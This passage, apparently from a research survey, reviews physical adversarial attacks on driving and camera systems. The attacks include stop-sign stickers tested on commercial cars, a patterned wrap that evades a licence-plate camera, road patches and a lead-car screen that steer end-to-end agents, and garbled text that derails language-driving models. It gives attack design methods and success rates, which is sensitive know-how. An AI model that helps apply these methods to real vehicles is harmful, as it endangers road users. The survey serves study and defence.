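The second finding is the Perspective-Shift Attack, which researchers from Munich presented in August and Laskov (2026) describes in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*. The attacker places special tape over a lidar or camera. Having to touch the car limits who can carry out the attack, but both sensors are accessible from outside, and Laskov doubts that owners regularly check them for tape. Tape can also stay in place for a whole journey, unlike a projected pattern.

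### What a second sensor can and cannot correct

Sensor fusion, which combines measurements from several kinds of sensor, is an obvious defence. Lidar does not match two pictures, so stripes that confuse a stereo camera should not confuse lidar in the same way. *What Would Trojans Do?* (2023) found that attacks on the camera alone had limited effect on vehicles with several kinds of sensor. Fusion can also protect the lidar. Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) showed in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* that false lidar signals that had fooled lidar-only systems could not disrupt a system that also used a camera.

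Hallyburton and colleagues defeated the protection by placing false lidar points along the camera's line of sight to a real object. The camera image did show an object in that direction, and because a single camera measures direction much better than distance, its image was not a reliable check on the false distance. *What Would Trojans Do?* likewise treats lidar security as critical to the whole vehicle. It evaluates five attacks on lidar, using simulators and recorded driving data, and proposes a monitor that checks for disagreement between sensors.

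A car with both a stereo camera and lidar needs a rule for when to brake if their readings conflict. If it brakes when either sensor detects a close obstacle, stripes that make an obstacle seem farther away do little harm, because the lidar still detects it, but stripes that make it seem closer can cause needless braking. If the car brakes only when both sensors detect a close obstacle, fooling the camera alone can no longer cause needless braking, but it can prevent necessary braking. A third sensor would allow a majority vote, which helps as long as one attack cannot affect two of the three.

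Sensor fusion can also leave a delay before false readings are detected. In a USENIX paper, Jongsoo Han and Seulbae Kim studied two widely used drone control systems that combine a fast gyroscope with slower satellite positioning. False gyroscope readings changed the drone's flight immediately, but the inconsistency showed up in the satellite data only later. Their attack steered drones into a 10-metre-radius target area in more than 85% of attempts and also worked on real drones.

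Domeke and colleagues argue that lidar and radar may still detect a pedestrian when pulsed light spoils the camera's picture, though they did not test this. They add that a system may keep relying on a spoiled picture if the camera reports no fault. Lidar and radar may also be unable to recover lane markings, the colour of a traffic light or the number on a speed limit sign.

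## Stickers on traffic signs, tested on cars sold to the public

When a traffic sign has a sticker on it, the camera records both accurately and the error arises in the model that interprets the picture, whereas stripes and pulsed light corrupt the camera's measurements. Researchers have published sticker attacks since 2017, but most tested them only on models they trained or downloaded themselves. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) lists more than a dozen attacks on sign readers, many of which need white-box access, meaning access to the model's internals. Carmakers generally keep those internals secret.

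### The first stop-sign stickers

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) showed that black and white stickers could make a classifier label a real stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign. The classifier made this error in every image taken in the laboratory and in 84.8% of the video frames taken from a moving car. The researchers had built the classifier and knew its internals. It classified 91% of ordinary test images correctly.

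A car sees a sign from a steadily changing distance and angle, in whatever light there is. A pattern computed for a single photograph often stops working when the view changes. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced the standard remedy, expectation over transformation. The attacker looks for one change δ that works well on average over many views, by making this quantity as small as possible:

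average over views t of L(t(x + δ)).

Here x is the sign, t is one way of seeing it (closer, tilted, darker), and L measures how far the model's output is from the label the attacker wants.

Eykholt and colleagues used photographs of real signs as well as simulated changes, because simulation can miss physical effects. They confined the pattern to the sign, since an attacker doesn't control the background, and favoured colours that a printer can reproduce. A camera can't register the very faint changes that work in image files, so the stickers had to be visible. The researchers shaped them to look like graffiti, which most people expect on a street sign and ignore.

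A pattern can have a high average effect across views and still fail in one of them. Suppose a pattern must lower the stop-sign score by 3 to make the model misread the sign, and the attacker checks ten views. One pattern lowers the score by 4 in every view. Another lowers it by 6 in nine views and not at all in the tenth. The second has the higher average, 5.4 against 4, but the model still reads the sign correctly in the tenth view. If one correct reading is enough for the car, only the first pattern works.

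The early results met with scepticism. According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), Lu and colleagues argued in 2017 that physical attacks were hard to achieve under realistic changes of view. They later showed that the stop-sign stickers did not fool the best detectors of the time. The classifier that Eykholt and colleagues attacked received pictures already cropped to the sign, whereas a detector must find the sign in the whole scene. Autonomous vehicles more commonly use detectors, according to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019). But Lu and two co-authors published an attack on detectors before the end of 2017, and Eykholt and colleagues published one in 2018.

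### A test track in the Negev

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) tested altered speed limit signs on a production car. They had no access to the internals of the car's sign reader, so they designed signs that fooled their own classifiers and relied on some of them fooling the car too. They expected fewer than 5% of the designs to work. To avoid printing hundreds of signs, they showed about 1,500 designs on a television, photographed them from different positions and ran the photographs through another classifier. About 100 designs fooled it in more than 90% of the views, and the researchers hand-picked the signs to print from these.

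The researchers then drove the car past the printed signs at 30 to 70 km/h, in changing light and from different positions in the lane. About 40% of the signs fooled the sign reader, and they did so on almost every lap. Unexpectedly, the system sometimes froze for about a minute, which the researchers counted as a successful attack. If the system showed nothing, they counted the attack as a failure, because they considered ignoring a doctored sign a reasonable response.

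The 40% figure applies only to stickers hand-picked through a long selection process and tested on one car. It is a poor guide to how well any given sticker would work on any given car, but a determined attacker could select stickers the same way.

### Four cars and thirty combinations

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) is the first large comparison of sticker and poster attacks on commercial cars. Only two of the earlier attacks that had worked physically had been tested on a commercial car, each on a single model. Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four models from 2023 and 2024. They don't name the four, but say they are among these five: Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

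The researchers used stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. One car could read only stop signs, two could read only speed limits and one could read both, which makes five pairs of car and sign. On each pair they tried three published attacks meant to keep the system from detecting the sign. RP2 is the stop-sign sticker method adapted for detectors, SIB dates from 2019 and FTE from 2022. None of the original teams had released its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt all three attacks with advice from their inventors. They computed each pattern on two publicly available detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and transferred it to the cars. They ran each of the 30 combinations of pair, attack and detector three times.

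The researchers drove at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons, starting about 50 metres from the sign. An attack succeeded if the car's display failed to show a stop sign before the car passed it, or a speed limit as the car went by. This is a system-level result for the sign reader but not for the whole car, because nobody measured braking or steering.

| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the commercial cars |
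|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

The attack failed in all three runs in 28 combinations and succeeded in all three in the other two. Both successes hid the stop sign from the same car, the one that reads both kinds of sign, but neither attack could hide a speed limit from it. The published rates did not predict these results. RP2, which had transferred worst between research models, worked every time in one combination, while FTE, which had the best published rate, never worked.

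Part of the drop from 51.6% to 6.67% comes from measuring success differently. The original papers mostly averaged over video frames, whereas Wang and colleagues counted whole approaches to a sign. They also ran each combination only three times, and an attack that works 60% of the time would fail all three runs in about 6% of cases. But attacks that work only some of the time should have produced some mixed results, and in all 30 combinations the three runs had the same outcome. The researchers say that more runs would have taken long enough for the light to change.

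Wang and colleagues estimate that their findings apply to at least 33.2% of the sign readers sold in the United States in 2023. That figure is probably too high because it includes every car sold by five brands, and the researchers tested only one model each from four of them.

### One clear view is enough

Wang and colleagues suspect that much of the gap comes from how cars store signs. Software that tracks objects in video typically discards an object within three seconds of its leaving view. To test whether the cars did the same, the researchers parked each one, displayed a sign in front of it for one or three seconds and took the sign away. They waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds and then drove past where the sign had been.

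Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory in every trial, even after a minute, and treated it as present until they passed the place where it had stood. The researchers call this spatial memorization. The design suits driving, because a new speed limit applies from the sign onwards and a stop sign matters until the car reaches it.

For an attacker who wants to hide a sign, it is a serious obstacle. Suppose the car has n moments at which it could recognise and store a sign, and an attack works at each moment with probability p, independently of the others. Hiding a real sign requires success at every moment, which has a probability of pⁿ. A false sign needs to fool the car only once, and the probability of that is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With ten moments, the two diverge sharply:

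| Success at each moment (p) | Hiding a real sign | Faking a sign |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Practically 0% | 65% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 35% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.99 | 90% | Nearly 100% |

Independence is a simplification, because neighbouring frames look much alike and a pattern that works in one will probably work in the next. If all ten moments always succeeded or failed together, both probabilities would equal p. For p = 0.9, the chance of hiding a sign from a real car would probably lie between 35% and 90%.

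Spatial memorization can't fully explain the test results. The car without it resisted all six attacks on it, and the only car that any attack fooled had the feature. Other differences between the cars' sign-recognition systems must also matter, but outsiders can't inspect them. Maps are an unlikely cause, because no map shows a temporary sign on a parking roof.

### Scoring the whole approach

Wang and colleagues turned the same reasoning into two success rates that other researchers can compute without a car. They divide the distance d over which a model can detect a sign into k equal stretches and measure fᵢ, the share of frames in which the attack works on stretch i. A car that travels at speed v and needs t seconds to memorise a sign has d/(vt) chances to do so. The system-level rates for hiding attacks (SysHA) and for attacks that make a sign appear (SysAA) are

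SysHA = f₁^(d/(kvt)) × f₂^(d/(kvt)) × … × f_k^(d/(kvt)),

SysAA = 1 − (1 − f₁)^(d/(kvt)) × (1 − f₂)^(d/(kvt)) × … × (1 − f_k)^(d/(kvt)).

They first applied SysHA to white-box attacks, using printed stop signs outdoors at distances of up to 30 metres. They averaged the results over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph and over memorising times between 0.05 seconds and one second.

| Attack | Average over frames | Worst 5-metre stretch | Whole approach (SysHA) |
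|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 10.0% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 56.6% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 3.1% | 5.2% |

RP2 hid the sign in every frame between 25 and 30 metres, but in only a tenth of the frames between 5 and 10 metres, where a car would probably have detected the sign and stored it. Once this storage was taken into account, the success rates of two of the attacks fell to 6.6% or less. SIB still succeeded 45.1% of the time because there was no range of distances at which it was as weak. When Wang and colleagues transferred the attacks to six other detectors, the attacks hid the sign in an average of 39.1% of frames but succeeded on only 12.6% of approaches.

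These figures depend heavily on how fast a car memorises a sign. The shortest display in the tests was one second, which was always long enough for the three cars with a memory, so memorising could take much less time. For RP2 at 30 mph, the formula gives about 15% if memorising takes one second and about 2% if it takes half a second.

The rooftop test may also have understated how well the stickers work on a road, because its low speed gave the cars many more chances to memorise the sign than they would get in traffic. A car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph but only about three seconds at 35 mph. If memorising takes one second and the attack blocks each attempt with a probability of 0.9, then by the formula it would hide the sign in about 9% of approaches at 5 mph and 71% at 35 mph.

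Measuring success over a car's whole approach, instead of frame by frame, favours attackers who create false signs. SIB includes a pattern that makes a detector report a stop sign where none exists. In the white-box tests, this pattern was only about a third as effective as SIB's hiding pattern when measured by frames, but over a whole approach it reached 87.6%, compared with 45.1% for hiding. After transfer to other models, the figures were 64.2% and 12.4%. Wang and colleagues did not test false signs on the four cars, so this advantage remains a prediction for commercial products. An attacker could also put up an ordinary stop sign, which every system is meant to obey.

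An attack that changes one sign into another, such as 30 into 80, is harder to score. If the car keeps its first reading, the attack has to work at the greatest distance. If later readings replace earlier ones, the attack has to work just before the car reaches the sign. How the four cars handle this is unknown. The signs on the Negev track were altered to read as other signs, which may be one reason they worked so much better than the hiding attacks.

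### Rare failures in a large fleet

Researchers have disagreed about the danger of sticker attacks since the first ones appeared. Some think that laboratory attacks overstate the danger, and the commercial tests strongly support this view. Three of the most promising attacks, carefully rebuilt and tried in good light, mostly had no effect. A driver can also still see the sign under the sticker, and in many cars the system only displays what it has read.

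The counterargument is that a rare failure matters if it is fully reliable. The 6.67% is the share of combinations that worked, not the chance that a passing car will miss a sign, because an attacker can choose the combination. Anyone who can rent the vulnerable model can try patterns on it until one works, as the researchers in effect did. Suppose 5,000 cars pass a junction every day and 3% of them are that model. A pattern that always works on it would hide the stop sign from 150 cars a day until somebody cleaned the sign, and testing the other cars would not reveal the problem.

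The second argument is right about how to read the number, but a missing symbol on a display causes harm only if the driver relies on the system or the car acts on the reading by itself, as some Teslas can. How tracking, planning and control software respond to such errors is a separate question. The evidence so far shows that published attacks can reliably disable one sign reader on sale, despite the low overall rate and the car's memory. It doesn't show that stickers can disable sign readers in general. Wang and colleagues reported the flaw to the manufacturer but could not determine its cause.

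Spatial memorization should also make hiding attacks easier to defend against. A filter that counters the sticker for one second may be enough, since the car then keeps the sign in memory. Against a false sign, the filter has to work at every moment, and a mistake stays in memory until the car has passed the spot.

### A patterned car and a licence-plate camera

A demonstration in August 2026 tested another deployed product, a roadside camera from the US company Flock Safety that logs passing vehicles and their licence plates. Even without an attacker, small error rates matter because the cameras scan 20 billion vehicles a month. Hughes (2026), in *Auto Journalists Harassed By Cops Just A Result Of Flock Cameras Working*, calculates that the 99% accuracy Flock claims would still mean 200 million mistakes a month.

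Bill Swearingen, a security professional, and the video producer Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with a computer-generated pattern and presented it at Def Con, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. According to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026), Swearingen had trained a model to draw patterns, test them against detection software and adjust them whenever the software still recognised the object. He reported about 31 million tests and said the patterns could defeat all 11 open-source detectors he tried.

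The pattern was meant to defeat the detection software. The security company Bitdefender reports that the camera recorded the car as it drove past, but the software logged nothing. Swearingen said this proved that the pattern worked. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* pointed out that this was a single test and that Donut Media had not yet released its video.

A later account of the team's tests, Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026), is less encouraging. The camera identified the unwrapped Yaris as a vehicle with more than 90% confidence. Swearingen says that the camera takes and stores a photograph only if its confidence is at least 75%, so the pattern had to bring it below that level. The camera still detected the car when the pattern covered the bodywork, and at times the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team also covered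 the windows, which blocked the driver's view.

The team tested only whether one camera would trigger for one car. They did not show that the software would misread the plate in a stored photograph, or that the wrap would work on other cameras. Covering the windows also both enlarged the pattern and hid the glass, which helps make a car recognisable. A run with a plain wrap over the same windows would have shown whether the pattern mattered, but Carscoops mentions none. If the camera triggers whenever a single frame exceeds the threshold, the pattern has to work in every frame, just as it does for someone hiding a stop sign.

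Paganini's summary in *Project noRecognition* (2026) mentions "significant gaps between simulation and real-world use". In Fast Company's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026), Swearingen says that he has beaten every individual model he has tested, but that he hasn't yet solved transfer, which would require one pattern that works on many models at once. He has a commercial interest in solving it, since he is selling patterned clothing through a crowdfunding campaign that had raised more than $40,000. He keeps his strongest patterns off the internet so that camera operators can't train their models on them.

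## Small errors in driving systems that steer and brake

In the tests on commercial cars, an attack counted as successful if a symbol failed to appear on a display. In a car that steers and brakes by itself, a wrong reading has to pass through several more stages, where some errors disappear and others grow, before it affects the steering or braking.

### From a missed pedestrian to a collision

Traditional driving software has four stages. A detector marks the objects in each picture, and a tracker links these marks over time to estimate each object's position and speed. A planner then chooses a path, and a controller turns it into steering, throttle and brake commands.

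Suppose an attack makes the detector miss a pedestrian in 70% of pictures, and the tracker drops an object only after ten misses in a row, which take half a second at 20 pictures per second. The attack then needs an unbroken run of misses, much like an attack that hides a sign. If the misses are independent, the chance that the detector missed the pedestrian in all of the last ten pictures is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%. At a miss rate of 95%, the chance is 60%. Real misses tend to cluster, which makes long runs more common.

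The planner leaves a safety margin, so a 10-centimetre error in a pedestrian's position hardly matters. But if the system no longer detects the pedestrian at all, the planner won't brake for them.

Steering errors also have to overcome the car's inertia. Suppose a wrong command accelerates the car sideways at 2 metres per second squared. After t seconds the car has moved ½ × 2 × t² = t² metres sideways. Doubling the acceleration would double this distance, but doubling the duration would quadruple it. If the command lasts for one picture (0.05 seconds), the car moves 2.5 millimetres before the next picture lets the software correct the error. If it lasts 1.3 seconds, the car moves 1.7 metres, which is enough to cross the lane line, because a 1.8-metre-wide car in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane has 0.9 metres on each side.

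An early attack on lane keeping used such a lasting push. Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Security of Deep Learning based Lane Keeping System under Physical-World Adversarial Attack*, designed road patches that looked like dirt. Once a patch has moved the car slightly, the camera sees the road from a new position, and a pattern computed for the previous picture may no longer work. The researchers therefore had to account for how each picture depends on the steering before it. In preliminary results, the car left its lane in as little as 1.3 seconds. According to Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, the team's fuller study, *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020), showed that patches could push a car using lane centring out of its lane within a driver's reaction time. Even a driver who is watching the road might therefore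 react too late.

*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) found less alarming results for patterns that hide objects such as stop signs and pedestrians. It tested three published attacks on four detectors and measured system-level outcomes such as collisions. According to Nguyen and colleagues' summary, attacks that caused more than 70% missed detections could still fail to change what the car did once tracking, planning and control were running. The study then proposed a new attack that takes these later stages into account, so its findings don't show that hiding attacks are harmless.

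The two results are compatible. The road patch pushed the car steadily in one direction, and its designers had accounted for the car's movement. The hiding patterns had to cause consecutive misses, but their designers had tried only to fool the detector.

### Software that can overrule the model

In a modular system, engineers can inspect what each stage passes to the next. An end-to-end system uses one network to turn camera images directly into a path or driving commands. Developers can train the whole network for good driving, but it produces no intermediate list of detected objects for other software to check.

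Most end-to-end systems still have some conventional software after the network. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, looked at nine agents, or complete driving programs, with public code. All had entered the CARLA Leaderboard, an annual competition in the CARLA simulator. In six of them, the network predicts waypoints, a row of points for the car to drive through. A PID controller then turns these into commands by adding three terms:

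command = K₁ × (current error) + K₂ × (sum of past errors) + K₃ × (change in error).

The error is the difference between where the car should be heading and where it is heading, and engineers choose the three constants.

Wong and colleagues attacked three agents (NEAT, TCP and Rails) with patches on a simulated road. They knew the weights of each agent's network but had no access to its other software. Patches meant to stop the car worked on all three agents. With TCP, three repeats gave the same result, while a patch of random noise had no effect. But the researchers switched off the simulator's lighting effects on the patch, which made the attack easier than it would be on a real road.

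None of the steering patches worked at first. On a straight road, TCP's network produced waypoints that pointed left, but the car did not follow them, because TCP has a rule that steers the car towards the next GPS target on the route if the waypoints point too far away from it. When the researchers disabled TCP's rules, the patch made the car leave its lane. NEAT still followed the road with its rules off, probably because its PID controller smoothed out the patch's weaker effect. The researchers estimate that the GPS rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town.

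No component of the three agents overruled the needless stop. Designers usually treat stopping as the safe choice. The GPS rule helps only if the position is correct, and Wong and colleagues assumed that the attacker could not falsify it. They also cite earlier research in which such rules caused mistakes in ordinary driving.

Some newer planners apply no such check. They give each path in a fixed set a learned score and choose the highest. If a safe path scores 0.52 and an unsafe one 0.50, a small change in the picture can reverse their order, and the car's whole path changes at once. In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) attacked four such planners, one of which chooses among 16,384 paths. In one experiment, they edited recorded pictures to put a patch on nearby vehicles. They then counted how often the chosen path led to an unsafe time to collision, which is the gap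 to another vehicle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing.

| Planner | Unsafe time to collision, no patch | Random patch | Computed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 4.9% | 7.1% | 22.8% |
| GTRS-DP | 9.5% | 9.3% | 10.9% |
| GTRS-Aug | 2.7% | 2.6% | 8.5% |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.8% | 1.0% | 2.6% |

The rise from 4.9% to 22.8% is the worst of the four results, and a random patch alone raised the rate by about two percentage points. The rates for GTRS-Aug and GTRS-Dense, which have extra scores for dangers such as collisions, still roughly tripled, but from a low level. The study's attack success rates are less informative than the table because the random patch also "succeeded" in 42% to 55% of cases, while hardly affecting safety in three of the four planners.

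The attackers knew the planners' weights. The test was open-loop, using pictures from recorded drives, so a bad choice did not change what the camera saw next. Bouzidi and colleagues suggest adding a safety filter that checks the chosen path before the car follows it. The TCP experiment supports this idea, since a simple rule stopped an attack that had already fooled the network.

### Brief errors and lasting ones

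In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) tested two end-to-end agents, Transfuser and Interfuser, in a closed loop and varied how often the attack occurred. The agents drove a 1,130-metre route through heavy traffic in the CARLA simulator, making 20 decisions per second. The researchers disturbed only the cameras. They simulated three attacks: blur, which sound waves can cause by disturbing a camera's stabiliser; coloured stripes from electromagnetic interference; and faint pixel changes that make detectors register "ghost" objects.

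CARLA's driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence. The penalty is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. Blur gave the clearest results:

| Pictures blurred | Transfuser's score | Interfuser's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
| Every 11th | 36 | 70 |
| Every 4th | 18 | 26.1 |
| All | 0.1 | 1.5 |

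When the researchers blurred every fourth picture, Transfuser stayed an average of 0.13 metres from the middle of the lane, closer than its 0.23 metres without an attack. Yet it completed the route with a score of 18, which under these rules means it hit one pedestrian and two vehicles (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.18). The agent could correct its steering between blurred pictures, but it could not undo a collision. When the researchers blurred every picture, steering failed too. Interfuser strayed an average of 5.1 metres from the middle of its lane and completed only 9% of the route.

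Both agents also had lidar, which the attack did not alter. Lidar did not prevent these failures, perhaps because the agents combine its data with the camera's inside one network instead of using it as a separate check.

The other two attacks, interference and ghost objects, gave erratic results. Strong interference in every picture cut Transfuser's score to 0.3. The same interference in every fourth picture left the score at 100, but in every 11th picture it cut the score to 21.6. The scores come from one route and appear to come from single drives, in which a slight change of timing can decide whether a car meets a pedestrian. Blur followed a consistent pattern, but the figures for these two attacks don't support a ranking.

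Interfuser has a safety controller that limits the network's commands, and Sahu and colleagues credit it with the smaller losses. The controller also made the car slow and prone to unnecessary stops. Even without an attack, Interfuser ran out of time after 74% of the route. The researchers built a detector that compares overlapping camera views and consecutive pictures. It classified all 4,450 test cases correctly, but they had trained it on the same three attacks. They leave open what the car should do after an alarm.

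Text can also cause lasting errors. Some recent driving models take instructions in words and write out their reasoning, for example that they should slow down to keep their distance from the vehicle ahead. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) tested two such models from Nvidia, Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5. They kept the images unchanged and garbled the text with odd capitals, scrambled words and wrong characters, much as a faulty speech-recognition system might.

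In 50 simulated drives per model, researchers garbled the text again at every step. The attack on the car's path succeeded in 72% of drives with Alpamayo 1 and 48% with Alpamayo 1.5. An attack counted as successful if, for some stretch of the drive, the car strayed further from the reference path than it did with clean text, by more than a set margin. This didn't require a crash, and successful attacks on Alpamayo 1 added only three or four collisions. Alpamayo 1.5 often left the road even without an attack, which makes its results harder to interpret.

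The researchers also tested single predictions, where the car does not move and errors cannot build up. Even with up to 100 attempts to find a garbled text that worked, they changed the path by their standard in only 33.6% of cases for Alpamayo 1 and 11.5% for Alpamayo 1.5. In the closed loop, one random attempt per step did more damage. The two tests define success differently, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a drive offers many chances for an error and time for small errors to add up.

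Reading the model's reasoning would be an unreliable way to catch these errors, because changes in the reasoning were only weakly correlated with changes in the path. The path could go wrong while the explanation stayed much the same. It helped more to use a simple filter that converts the text to lower case, removes stray characters and matches each word to a short vocabulary. In Alpamayo 1, the filter reduced the share of cases with altered reasoning from 83.6% to 42.8% and made attacks on the path less successful. Malicious instructions in clean text had little effect on the models even without the filter.

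### Attackers who steer and plan

A patch on the road affects a car for a few seconds. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), Sun, Li and colleagues tried to control a car for a whole journey and take its passengers to the wrong place without a crash. The attacker drives about 12 metres ahead of the victim, with a screen on the back of the car and a camera that watches the victim. The researchers prepared five patches, meant to make the victim steer by −18, −6, 0, 6 or 18 degrees. During the drive, the attacker's software calculates the correction it needs,

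Δφ = −k₁·l − k₂·Δθ,

where l is the victim's sideways distance from the attacker's chosen route, Δθ is the error in its heading, and k₁ and k₂ are constants. The screen then shows the patch closest to that correction. Lane-keeping software works in much the same way, except that here the attacker's route replaces the lane.

In CARLA, the attack brought the victim to within 6 metres of the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes with each of the two agents tested, TCP and a language-based model called SimLingo. Across both agents, it succeeded on 25 of 26 routes with one junction and 20 of 26 with three. After the patch changed, the victim steered in the intended direction only about three-quarters of the time. The attack could still succeed because the attacker could see these failures and correct them.

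In tests on one route under 14 combinations of weather and light, the victim did not complete the attacker's route in three. Heavy rain blurred the screen in two of them, and reflected light from a low sun changed its colours in the third. A filter that smooths high-contrast areas of the picture reduced the attack's success against TCP from 13 to 9 of 14 single-junction routes, but in the four additional failures the victim still followed at least 98% of the attacker's route.

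Surprisingly, this attack could steer TCP when Wong and colleagues could not. The moving screen stays in view and adapts, unlike a patch on the road. The two teams also used different versions of the simulator, and Sun and colleagues do not report how TCP's GPS rule responded. They also do not report a test with a blank screen, which would show to what extent the victim just follows the car in front.

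Choi, Alfeld and Ma (2026), in *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems*, treat the whole attack as a plan. They describe the car as a state machine, a list of modes with rules for moving between them. In their example the modes are stopped, accelerating, lane keeping, decelerating, passing and parking. The attacker wants the car to reach a target mode as soon as possible and can try to force one action at each step. The probability of moving from mode s to mode s′ when the attacker tries to force action a† is

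T̃(s, a†, s′) = α·1[T(s, a†) = s′] + (1 − α)·Σₐ P(a|s)·1[T(s, a) = s′].

Here α is the chance that the attack works in mode s, and T(s, a) is the mode that follows action a. P(a|s) is the chance that the car would choose action a without an attack, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The first term covers a successful attack, and the second covers a failed one, after which the car behaves normally. Suppose a car in lane keeping normally slows down in 10% of steps, and the attacker can force it to slow down 30% of the time. The chance that it slows down is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37.

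Standard methods can then find the attacker's best action in every mode, which is not always the one most likely to work immediately. Suppose an attacker who wants to stop the car can make it decelerate with probability 0.8, and can then bring it to a full stop with probability 0.2. This route succeeds 16% of the time. If the attacker can instead make the car park with probability 0.4 and stop it from there with probability 0.9, that route succeeds 36% of the time, even though its first step is less likely to work. (This leaves out repeated attempts and stops that would have happened anyway.) The best attack during lane keeping can therefore depend on sensors that the car uses only when it parks.

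The effect of an error in the obstacle detector also depends on the car's driving style. A car designed to be very cautious will slow down and stop for a fake obstacle in its lane. A car designed to overtake will change lanes to get around the same obstacle, so an attacker who wants to stop it has to fake something larger, such as a blockage across several lanes.

Choi and colleagues describe this theoretical model as work in progress. It assumes that the attacker knows the state machine and the chance of success in each mode, and that a failed attack has no effect, whereas a real failed attack might trigger some third action. An end-to-end system may also have no explicit list of modes for an attacker to plan with. Still, the model suggests redesigning the transitions so that one false reading cannot lead to a dangerous mode, a defence that does not involve retraining any network.

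### Simulators, small vehicles and full-size cars

Nearly all of these closed-loop results come from simulators, where researchers can repeat a crash cheaply and safely. Tests on small vehicles use real cameras and light, but the driving task is usually much simpler.

Sun and colleagues tested their attack indoors with two Donkey Cars, which are small remote-controlled vehicles, and used a phone as the screen. The victim's steering averaged 1.4 degrees without a patch, −20.5 degrees (to the left) with the left patch and 13.1 degrees with the right patch. In a second room, it averaged 10 degrees with the right patch. The victim was always instructed to go straight and had no junctions to cross, so the test shows that the patches can steer a physical vehicle but not that they can divert one from its route.

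Nguyen and colleagues compared several kinds of attack on a small robot that followed a track at 1 to 2 metres per second. They tested each attack in ten runs, each with five seconds of normal driving and eight seconds of attack.

| Attack | Average change in steering value | Loss of frame rate |
|---|---|---|
| Altering the network's output before it reaches the controller | 0.72 | 0.3% |
| PGD on the camera picture | 0.42 | 68.5% |
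| Projecting false lane lines onto the track | 0.27 | 4.0% |
| Dropping pictures | Below 0.1 | 74.8% |

The largest change came from altering the network's output, when the network could no longer affect the error. The PGD result is harder to interpret because the robot's own computer had to calculate the attack, which made processing each picture take about 35 times as long. The settings also let the gradient move each pixel value by at most 0.1 from a random starting point up to 1 away from the original, so most of the disturbance was probably random noise.

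Losing three-quarters of the pictures hardly affected the steering, partly because the robot moved slowly. At 7.5 pictures per second, a robot moving at 2 metres per second travels 27 centimetres between pictures, while a car on a motorway at 30 metres per second would travel 4 metres. Tests with small vehicles can show that a pattern still works when viewed through a real camera, but they don't reliably show how much time a full-size car has to recover.

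There is little evidence from full-size cars. The clearest example is the stereo-camera test, in which projecting a pattern for half a second triggered emergency braking. *METADV* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform that could provide more evidence, but reports no attack results. The platform connects CARLA to laboratory vehicles and to commercial cars from makers such as Tesla, Xiaomi and Xpeng, and can record when a human driver takes over.

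### Which features absorb errors and which enlarge them

Many features that protect a car from one kind of error leave it open to another:

| Feature | Absorbs | Enlarges or lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking over time | Short gaps in detection | A false object that stays in memory |
| Steering feedback | Brief pushes | A steady push based on a false view of the road |
| Route check against GPS | Steering away from the route | Needless stops and errors in the GPS position |
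| Choice of the highest-scoring path | Changes that leave the same path on top | Small changes that put a different path on top |
| Cautious braking | Uncertainty about real obstacles | Fake obstacles |

The evidence is strongest for the route check, because the same patch worked once the researchers switched off TCP's rules. The evidence for Interfuser's safety controller is weaker, since Interfuser and Transfuser also differ in other ways. For tracking, the 2023 results are consistent with the arithmetic, but they come from whole systems and do not isolate the tracker's contribution.

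As in the earlier error recursion, feedback lets a brief steering error fade, but a steady push can still carry the car out of its lane. In braking, even a brief error matters, because a car that brakes half a second late at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres further before it starts to slow, and later corrections cannot recover that distance. A check on steering can therefore wait for a few more camera images, while a check on braking must work almost immediately without stopping the car for obstacles that do not exist.

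## Altered observations in AI weather forecasts

An AI weather model gets no new observations while it produces a forecast, whereas a self-driving car that drifts out of position gets a new image of the road a fraction of a second later. After the first step, the weather model works only from its own output, and some models finish a ten-day forecast in about a minute, long before new measurements could reveal an error. An attacker who can't tamper with the model itself must therefore alter the description of the atmosphere from which the forecast starts.

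### From observations to a grid

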